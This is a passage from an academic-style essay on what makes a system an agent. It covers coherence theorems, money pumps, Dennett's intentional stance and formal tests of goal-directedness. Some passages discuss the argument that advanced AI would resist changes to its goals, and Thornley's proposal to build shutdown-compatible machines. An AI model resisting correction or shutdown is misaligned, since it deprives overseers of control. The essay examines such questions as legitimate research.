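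In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a popular argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a superintelligent system would not make mistakes that humans could exploit, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, gather resources and resist changes to those goals. Shah replied that *every* system looks like a maximiser of some utility function, including the twitching robot, which nobody would call goal-directed. Being representable as a maximiser therefore does not make a system pursue a goal. Predicting that an AI system will have goals requires a further premise about what it cares about or how people will build it.

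The axioms exclude some behaviour if outcomes are snapshots of the world. For example, a system that pays to move from one state to another, and then pays to move back, has gained nothing if only the final state counts. But if outcomes are whole histories, any sequence of choices can fit the system's preferences. A tourist who buys a round trip ends where she started with less money, but she wanted the journey. Independence and continuity also hardly apply when the system knows for certain what each action will lead to.

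The same difficulty arises for researchers who try to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero in every state makes every policy optimal, because no policy can then do better than another. A skilled driver's behaviour is therefore consistent with her being indifferent to everything, including crashing. To get a sensible answer, Ng and Russell had to add criteria, such as preferring rewards under which departing from the observed policy would lose a lot of reward.

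*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses how a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is a *good* way to model it, and not merely a possible one. For the robot in the tank, the made-to-measure function U is a copy of the robot's policy with ones and zeros attached, so it takes at least as long to write down as the policy and predicts nothing further. The scores +10, −20 and 0 fit on one line, and an observer can use them to predict what the robot will do with a sensor it has never had. That prediction may turn out to be wrong, so a simple utility function over outcomes is a real hypothesis about a system.

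Shah accepts much of this. He expects that a machine which explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside a machine. We also have good reason to expect simple functions over outcomes from systems that people train on results, because such training penalises going round in circles. That reason comes from the training, not from the theorem. Requiring a simple function would not exclude the rock either, since "as low as the slope allows" is a short function that predicts very well where the rock will go. Whether such predictive success is ever enough for agency is a question about Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, not about utility theory.

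### Do inconsistent choosers lose out?

Systems that violate the axioms may reliably lose things they value, in which case capable systems should come to satisfy them. The usual argument for this is the *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a new professor in 1955 and three contracts, a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in both cases the extra prestige is worth the slightly lower pay. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean has already offered him A. For $20 the dean swaps it for C, for another $20 he swaps C for B, and for a third $20 he swaps B for A. The professor then has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

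This works only on somebody who considers one offer at a time. If the professor knows that there will be three offers, he can see that taking B would lead him to pay for A, so he stops at C. Gustafsson therefore designs a pump that works on people who think ahead. For example, the dean might announce that he will offer to settle on A for a small fee, then on B, then on C, and that accepting any offer ends the meeting. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with the fee, so he pays the fee. He would have kept A without paying if he had refused all three offers.

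Cyclic preferences do look like a defect. But Thornley, a philosopher, argues that for about fifteen years writers on AI safety have made a much stronger claim by citing a theorem that does not exist. The supposed theorem is that a system which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue *dominated strategies*, which are worse than some available alternative in a way the system cares about and better in none. Thornley points out that two of the theorems people cite for this, von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, do not mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does mention them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

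Completeness is the weakest of the axioms, and Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable as early as 1962. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out. A money pump can exploit these gaps too. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, since she has no preference between them, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar for the same reason, which leaves her with the original egg and a dollar less.

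But her preferences do not force her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes strictly less than an option she has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, she would then refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Suppose her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can plan ahead. Then this policy protects her from every pump of this type without ever requiring her to act against a preference, even though she still has no utility function. This also weakens Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, because they all assume completeness.

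Shah objected that weaker theorems of this sort are easy to prove. Suppose a system would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, pay again to move from world 2 to world 3, and then return to world 1 for free. Anyone could profit by leading it around this cycle, so a system that cannot be exploited this way does not have such preferences. Thornley accepts the proof, but ruling out cycles is much weaker than requiring a utility function.

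In reply to Thornley, Gustafsson points out that when the woman is holding the album and someone offers her the egg minus a dollar, the undamaged egg is no longer available. He asks why an option she can't have any more should affect what she does. His arguments rest on the principle that only what can still happen bears on a choice, which he calls *decision-tree separability*. Thornley's policy violates this principle. The need to avoid the money pump cannot by itself justify the policy, since she could also avoid the pump by completing her preferences. This is a serious objection to the policy as an account of rational choice. It is a weaker objection to the policy as a prediction about machines, because a designer can build the policy in whether or not the machine would have a reason to follow it.

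*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a reply that bears more directly on machines. Suppose two friends share a mushroom pizza, and each can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy, so they refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and never get the later chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes a weak standard, which a system meets if it has no money pump, from a strong one, which it meets if it never passes up a certain gain. The friends meet only the weak one. They would do better to agree in advance to accept some swaps they would otherwise veto, which would fill the gap in their joint preferences. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with incomplete preferences to complete them in this way.

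Thornley replied that friends who expected the pepperoni could plan for it without completing their preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees hide this. Thornley then extended his rule to agents that have only probabilities for later trades, which seems to answer the objection. A more damaging problem, which he concedes, is that a system with a preferential gap has no particular reason to keep it, since filling the gap would not lead to any action that the system now disprefers. He calls this a serious limitation of his own plan to use incomplete preferences to build machines that let people shut them down.

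Thornley appears to be right that no theorem shows that capable systems must maximise expected utility. There may still be pressure in that direction, as *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues. But the pressure can act only on something that already has preferences. The dean can exploit the professor because the professor would rather keep his $60. The twitching robot has no preferences, so it is unclear what exploiting it would mean. Money pumps may therefore explain why an agent would become more consistent, but they cannot explain what makes something an agent.

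### People, bees and jays

If agency required consistent maximising, people might not qualify as agents. The economist Maurice Allais showed why in 1953 with a pair of choices, which are easiest to follow as bets on a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Bet | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
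| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. Option A pays $1m on every ticket, while B pays $1m on the first 89, $5m on the next 10 and nothing on the last. C and D pay nothing on the first 89 tickets. C pays $1m on the other 11, while D pays $5m on the next 10 and nothing on the last. Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because a 10 per cent chance is nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times larger. No utility function allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(0) and the second requires it to be smaller. The first 89 tickets pay the same within each pair, so by the independence axiom they should make no difference, and without them the two choices are identical. Savage admitted that he chose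 A and D when he first met the problem, and he decided that he had made a mistake.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a version with smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of their 72 respondents, 82 per cent took the certain prize in the first choice, 83 per cent took the riskier bet in the second, and 61 per cent did both, which is the inconsistent pattern. Regret may well make winning nothing after turning down a certain prize worse than simply winning nothing, and counting it as a worse outcome would make these choices consistent. But if an observer can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice can count against the theory, because some utility function will trivially fit any behaviour.

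Some animals violate transitivity, an even more basic axiom. Sharoni Shafir (1994) let honeybees choose between pairs of artificial flowers from a graded series, in which flowers with larger rewards also had deeper tubes. Some bees had intransitive preferences, which Shafir took as support for the idea that bees compare flowers feature by feature instead of giving each flower its own value. Gustafsson gives a human example of intransitive preferences. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case she takes the smaller amount for her health. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three.

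Thomas Waite (2001) tested grey jays by putting one raisin 28 cm into a wire tube, two raisins 42 cm in, or three raisins 56 cm in, and letting the birds choose between two tubes at a time. Jays presumably feel less safe further into a tube. The birds preferred one raisin to two and two raisins to three. Transitivity requires that they also prefer one to three, but they did not.

Neither result shows that the animals were doing badly. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007) that an animal doing the best it can for its survival and reproduction may still choose intransitively. The options it has now can indicate what it will find later, so the value of one option may depend on what it is paired with. If so, a jay could maximise its fitness and still have inconsistent preferences between tubes. The jays and bees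 are therefore weaker evidence than the Allais choices that living agents fail to optimise *anything*, but they are good evidence against requiring an agent to have one stable ranking of the things it chooses between. One could still require an agent's choices to be roughly consistent most of the time, but the theorems do not provide this looser requirement.

Even consistent choices can mislead an observer about the chooser. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe her choices, her welfare and her view of what ought to be done. He separated *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it leaves you no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act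 from commitment, and may knowingly choose what is worse for you. An economist can always define "preference" so that the committed person gets what she prefers, but only by fitting the definition to whatever she does, which would also make a rock a maximiser.

Sen tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first boy protests that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. A utility function fitted to the first boy's choices would represent him as preferring small apples, even though he objects to getting one.

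## Agency as description: the intentional stance, reference frames and formal tests

An observer can fit a utility function to anything, but only some of these functions help predict what a system will do next. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. On this view, an observer can find out whether a machine is an agent by trying to predict its behaviour in this way.

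### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett described three strategies for prediction, which he called stances. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the laws of physics and what she knows about a system's materials. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals. As the room cools, one metal shrinks more than the other, so the strip bends and closes the circuit that turns on the heater. From the *design stance*, she ignores the materials and relies on what the device is for. She can predict that turning the dial to 20°C will keep the room at about 20°C, as long as nothing is broken. From the *intentional stance*, she works out what the system should believe and want, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. She might say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C and turns on the heater when it believes the room is colder. If someone held a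 hot lamp next to it on a cold night, she would predict that the heater will go off, because the thermostat will falsely believe that the room is warm.

The intentional stance gives a correct prediction about the lamp, but the physical and design stances give it just as easily. With a chess program, however, predicting the next move from the physical stance would mean tracking billions of electrical states, and predicting it from the design stance would mean working through the code. From the intentional stance, anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that the program will take an undefended queen.

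Dennett saw that his test might count everything as having beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined someone claiming that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew that, so talking about its beliefs gives us no new predictions. A stone fails the test for a similar reason. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and not some other path, whereas Newton's laws do.

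Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. He was willing to credit it with a handful of beliefs, but noticed that nothing inside it ties them to rooms or heat. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined giving it an eye to spot people shivering and an ear to hear them say they are cold. Each addition narrows what the thermostat's internal states could be about and makes the thermostat harder to predict without mentioning beliefs. Dennett thought that real beliefs do not suddenly appear at any point in this process.

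### A useful fiction or a real pattern

One can read Dennett as saying that beliefs and desires are only tools for the person making the prediction. He himself explored an odd consequence of this instrumental reading. Martians intelligent enough to predict everything people do from physics alone would have no use for the intentional stance, so it seems that, for them, humans would not be agents. A game-playing program would likewise stop being an agent for anyone with a big enough computer.

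Dennett denied that this follows. If the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares, they can predict every movement of her fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who did not see this would be missing something real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett generalised the point by arguing that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, even if nobody has found that description. On this reading, an observer discovers that a system has a goal. But Dennett allowed that two people may pick out different patterns in the same behaviour, each tolerating different errors, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

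If agency is a useful fiction, an optimiser is an agent for anyone who benefits from describing it as one. But if agency is a real pattern, the optimiser is an agent when its goal summarises its behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does, whether or not anyone needs the summary.

### What an observer has to choose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has agency always depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They adapt four conditions from a definition by Barandiaran and others. To have agency, a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that to apply any of these conditions, an observer must first make a choice that the system does not determine.

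For the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may count it as part of herself or as part of the world, depending on what she is doing with it. Software has the same ambiguity. If a program processes its observations with a neural network, one can treat the whole network as the agent, or only the last few layers, with the earlier ones as part of the environment. This choice can affect some of the quantities researchers calculate, including the optimal policy.

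To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, an observer needs a model of what causes what. A wrecking ball and its operator supply the energy that knocks down a wall, whereas a bird supplies the energy for its own wingbeats. In harder cases, two reasonable choices of which variables to include in the model can give opposite answers.

Goals are even less fixed, since every behaviour fits some reward function. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C, and an observer could describe doing so as its goal. To rule out such descriptions, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or useful ones.

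Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat responds differently to cold and warm rooms, so in one sense it adapts. But its rule for responding to temperature stays the same, so an observer who requires the rule to change will say it does not adapt.

Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical". They offer neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a reference frame, but suggest both as future work. Some of their supporting claims are weaker than their conclusion. For example, they claim only that *there are cases* in which two plausible sets of variables disagree about the source of action. This leaves open whether some systems, such as healthy adult humans, count as agents on every reasonable frame.

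A property can depend on the reference frame without being up to the observer. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track, and nobody chooses either number. Physicists can convert speeds between frames, and until someone can do something similar for agency, the comparison with physics is only suggestive.

### An organism that makes its own boundary

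The strongest objection comes from the biology of self-producing systems. A bacterium makes its own boundary, the membrane, and would die without it. A boundary drawn through the middle of the cell is a worse frame, because half a cell cannot keep itself going. We have no comparable way to decide whether a thermostat ends at its plastic case or includes the heater. On this view, the boundary is arbitrary for the thermostat but not for the bacterium, which is part of why only the bacterium is an agent.

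A defender of frame-dependence can reply that somebody still had to choose self-production as the criterion. A biologist who studies how spiders catch food might include the web in the boundary, since the spider makes and repairs that too. The defender can add that the boundary is only one of the four conditions. Abel and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other conditions, but say their argument does not rest on it alone.

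The point about the spider shows that a biologist has to choose a criterion, but not that the choice is arbitrary. Self-production explains why a cell stays in one piece and why puncturing it can kill it, and a boundary through the middle of the cell explains neither. So the objection seems right about the boundary, but it weakens the argument as a whole less, because identifying the membrane does not settle what the cell's goal is or which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. To settle those questions, the biologist would have to show that self-maintenance gives the cell a goal.

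### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Some researchers have turned the descriptive view into something they can calculate. Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A *device* explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

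P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals considered, and M_device is the same average over all the mechanical rules. The averaging penalises vague explanations, because a set of rules that could produce almost any behaviour gives little probability to what the system actually did.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, and the possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The odds for an agent were higher still, at nearly 100,000 to one, when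 the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though 36 would have been enough, because this balloon was hard to reach by accident. Random movement had a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device. In another run the triangle changed its target halfway, and the odds favoured the agent explanation only if the observer had allowed for changes of goal.

Orseau and colleagues did not run the test on a thermostat, but they discuss it and place it on a "knife edge". "If the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heater" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". Applying their formulas to a small example shows how easily the verdict can change. Suppose the thermostat turns the heater on after each of ten cold readings and off after each of ten warm ones. The device explanation has to learn separately what the thermostat does in the cold and in the warmth.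 It gives each set of ten a probability of 1/11, or 1/121 for both. The agent explanation, with keeping the room near the setting as its only possible goal, has to learn only how often the thermostat makes mistakes, and it gives the whole record a probability of 1/21. The chance that the thermostat is an agent is then

(1/21) ÷ (1/21 + 1/121) ≈ 0.85

If the observer starts with ten equally likely goals, and the other nine predict the switching no better than a coin toss, M_agent falls to about 1/210. The chance of agency falls to 37 per cent, even though the thermostat has not changed.

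### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test considers only a system's actual behaviour. A rock might happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and its "behaviour" would be ideal for stopping the water, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

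Let m be the way in which the system's actions lead to outcomes, and π the policy that the system settles on. Writing do(m) for an experimenter's setting m deliberately, the central condition is that for some m and m′,

P(π | do(m)) ≠ P(π | do(m′))

The system must also stop adapting in this way when its actions have no effect, since otherwise it would not be adapting *for the sake of* an outcome.

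Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also switch if the ice usually sends it the wrong way. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that cheese is its goal and position only a means to it.

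Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change in the experiment. They did not run it on real animals or machines.

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, however, a thermostat is clearly not an agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes what would happen if somebody connected one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room got cold, the thermostat would switch on the air conditioner, making the room colder still, and it would never correct the mistake. But if its designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for most systems that learn by reinforcement. The training process adapts to a changed environment,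 but once training stops, the policy usually does not.

This verdict is awkward for anyone who thinks a bacterium is an agent and a thermostat is not. If sugar always came with a poison the bacterium could not detect, it would probably keep swimming towards the sugar, although after many generations its descendants might not. The bacterium would then qualify as an agent only when considered together with its evolutionary history, just as the thermostat qualifies only when considered together with its designers.

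### Scoring how well a goal predicts

A yes-or-no test fits badly with the idea that agency comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also object that Kenton and colleagues do not define which variables count as descriptions of how the world works. They show that one can draw the mouse example with or without such variables, and that the procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), scores how much better a utility function predicts a system's actions than random guessing does.

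The method starts with a model of what a system pursuing utility U might do at different levels of competence. For a single decision, the model chooses action a in situation s with probability

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × E[U | a, s]) ÷ Σ exp(β × E[U | a′, s]), summing over every available action a′

When β is 0, the model acts at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β fits the real system best:

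MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)]

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, and that U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utilities by any number other than zero doesn't change the score.

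MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid in which the wind sometimes pushes the system towards a cliff. When they mixed more random moves into an optimal policy, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four, because more policies would then succeed by luck. However, the score stayed high when the method searched for a utility function instead of using the given one. The policy always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal explained it better than the one they had specified.

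MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but their results imply how one would score. The maximum score for a choice between two actions is log 2, or 0.69, and a system reaches it if it always takes the only best action. A thermostat that always switches correctly therefore scores as high as the perfect mouse. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, its score for keeping the room near the setting is still 0.69, because a system that reliably does the worst thing scores as high on MEG as one that reliably does the best. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the former a negative score.) If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the score is 0, because a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot influence.

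A rock can also score 0.69 if an observer treats its rolling left or right as a decision. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its goal can be to perform its own actions, so they suggest considering only goals about other things, such as states of the world.

The three tests give these verdicts on the simpler cases:

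| Test | Rock | Thermostat | Trained game-playing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Device | Close call | Agent, since "it wants to win" is far simpler than its mechanism |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent without its designers | Usually not an agent once training stops |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Up to 0.69, if its direction counts as a decision | 0.69 per decision | High if it plays well |

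Some of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. A trained program can be easy to predict from its goal and still be unable to adapt if someone changes the rules. But each test's result for the thermostat also depends on the observer's choice of possible goals, system boundary or variables to measure. This dependence supports Abel and colleagues' claim better than their philosophical argument does.

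### What competence requires

A system's goals may be more than an observer's description of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system can be good at pursuing many different goals only if its policy contains accurate information about its environment.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the system can see which state it is in, and that it has at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states must not change over time. The system receives a goal and responds without randomness. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the dock, then the sugar", or alternatives, such as "reach either the dock or the sugar". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the system's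 chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They do not assume that the system has consistent preferences or works in a particular way inside.

Let P be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. An observer can then use the policy alone to calculate an estimate P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a robot's motor moves it forward 80 per cent of the time, and the robot always achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible success rate. If it can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate is within 0.2 of the truth. At depth 101, it is within about 0.06.

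In the proof, an observer offers the robot a series of bets, each with two ways to succeed over ten attempts to move forward. If the robot first turns left, it succeeds if the motor works at most k times. If it first turns right, it succeeds if the motor works more than k times. When k is 7, "more than 7" has a 68 per cent chance of being true, so an optimal robot turns right. When k is 8, "at most 8" has a 62 per cent chance, so it turns left. From this switch, the observer can infer, without looking inside the robot, that the motor works roughly three-quarters of the time or slightly more. Bets over more attempts give a more precise answer.

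Richens and colleagues also extracted accurate models from systems much less competent than the theorem assumes. The theorem still allows a system to model rare events poorly, and a system that can only pursue goals for the next step need not contain a model at all. A thermostat is an example, since it reacts to the current temperature without planning ahead. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

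"Contain" has a weak meaning here. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. An earlier theorem of this kind, Levine says, does not show how, or whether, the system represents the model internally, and the same is true of this one.

Even so, the theorem rules out the view that anything is an agent if someone describes it as one. Once observers agree on the states and actions, they can offer the same bets, recover the same probabilities and check them against the world, and a rock would fail this test however they described it. Competence at many goals is therefore a real pattern in Dennett's sense, although its description still depends on a choice of variables.

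The observer supplies the goals, so the theorem does not show that they belong to the system. Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, so an observer cannot infer both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. For example, a robot that heads for a patch of toxin may be seeking sugar with an inaccurate map, or it may be seeking toxin with an accurate one.

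### A hungry mouse and a clockwork one

Suppose a hungry mouse and a clockwork mouse both go towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Both score 0.19 on MEG, and Orseau and colleagues' test gives both the same probability of being an agent. If the clockwork mouse has a chip that learns from experience, both will adapt when an experimenter moves the cheese, so both will count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition. If they were also equally good at a wide range of longer tasks, an observer could extract the same map from each.

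None of the tests measures whether getting the cheese matters to the mouse. The hungry mouse will starve if it keeps missing the cheese, but the clockwork mouse will keep moving until its spring runs down, whether or not it reaches any.

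## What philosophers of action require of an agent

When a woman raises her arm to vote, she does something. If the man next to her lifts it by the wrist, her arm may follow the same path, but the movement happens to her. An observer who recorded only the path of the arm could fit the same goal to both movements. Philosophers of action try to explain this difference. Starting inside the body isn't enough to make a movement an action, because the tremor of Parkinson's disease also starts there, and we don't regard the patient as the agent of the tremor, as Tomczyk (2024) points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*.

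### Acting for a reason

The usual answer goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe identified intentional actions as those about which one can ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason. The reason normally includes a goal and a way of reaching it. The account also covers things people do unintentionally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar she knows nothing about. Alerting the burglar still counts as something she does, because the same event is intentional under the description "turning on the light". If she had rolled onto the switch in her sleep, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so she would not have acted.

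Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the reason for which someone acts must also cause the action. A woman may want to light the room, want to annoy the neighbours, and know that flipping a switch will do both, yet flip it only for the light. Her reason is then the wish for light, because that wish caused her to flip the switch. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sets out what Davidson called a *primary reason*. It consists of a favourable attitude towards actions that have a certain property and a belief that this action, under a particular description, has that property. The woman favours actions that light the room and believes that flipping the switch is one of them.

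The robot in the tank seems to fit this account. Its score of 10 points for sugar serves as the attitude, its estimate of an 80 per cent chance serves as the belief, and together they cause the motor to turn. It is harder to say whether these numbers really are a desire and a belief. Dennett would allow it if the description helped to predict the robot's behaviour, but most supporters of the causal theory also require internal states that represent the world, and it is far from obvious that machines have them. Davidson, who was stricter still, held that a believer must understand that a belief can be true or false, and that this takes language, so only humans qualify. His condition excludes dogs and, presumably, newborn babies as well as the robot. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a more minimal version for AI systems. They ask whether a system acts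 on beliefs and desires, whether its actions are coherent given its model of the world, and whether an investigator can trace the actions to their causes.

### The climber who lets go

In 1973 Davidson described a gap in his own account. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He had the right desire and belief for letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally, and on the usual reading he did not act at all.

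In a similar story by Roderick Chisholm, a nephew driving off to kill his uncle for the inheritance accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Driving the car is still something the nephew does, and only the result is a coincidence. The climber's case is worse for the theory because the causal chain goes wrong earlier, between his state of mind and the movement of his hand.

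The obvious repair is to require that beliefs and desires cause the movement *in the right way*, but then the right way has to be specified. Davidson was pessimistic about doing this, and his theory is best read as giving only necessary conditions for action. Alvin Goldman thought the question was one for scientists. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed that a plan contained in the person's intention must guide what she does. Di Nucci thinks such repairs fail. In his view, the stories trouble us because the climber and the nephew lack control, which cannot be reduced to having the right thoughts beforehand.

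The same thing can go wrong in a machine. Suppose the robot correctly calculates that approaching is worth 4 points, but the burst of calculation overheats a relay, which jams the motor on and drives the robot into the sugar. Its estimate and scores have caused the movement they justified, but the robot has no more control over that movement than the climber has over his hands. On Russell and Norvig's definition, the robot is as rational as it would be if it had controlled the movement, because a table of its percepts and actions would contain the same correct entry either way. If Davidson's critics are right about the climber, a system's table can contain the best action, and the right reasons can cause the system's movement, without the system having acted.

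### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it takes place, and that causal theorists were wrong to look at what happens before it. His example is a driver coasting downhill, who may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the wheel or the brake. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready to intervene and could do so effectively. Di Nucci stresses that this control is passive. If the driver always had to *do* something to control the car, the account would explain action in terms of action. The climber has no such control, since the rope would go on slipping even if he changed his mind.

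Frankfurt thought that much simpler creatures guide their movements too. A walking spider moves its legs, but if a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the spider is not moving them. The teaching slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out the argument that the contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders as in people. Since spiders do not have intentions or deliberate, the argument goes, intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and so cannot explain it in people either.

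*Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, from the same course, objects that some spiders may have intentions, and cites research on *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. Helen Steward, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes one that two researchers watched in an Australian rainforest. After failing to tempt another spider out of the centre of its web, the *Portia* disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat its prey. That looks very much like keeping to an intention. A defender of Frankfurt could use a simpler animal instead, but the simpler the animal, the less obvious it is that the contrast in its life is the same as the one in ours.

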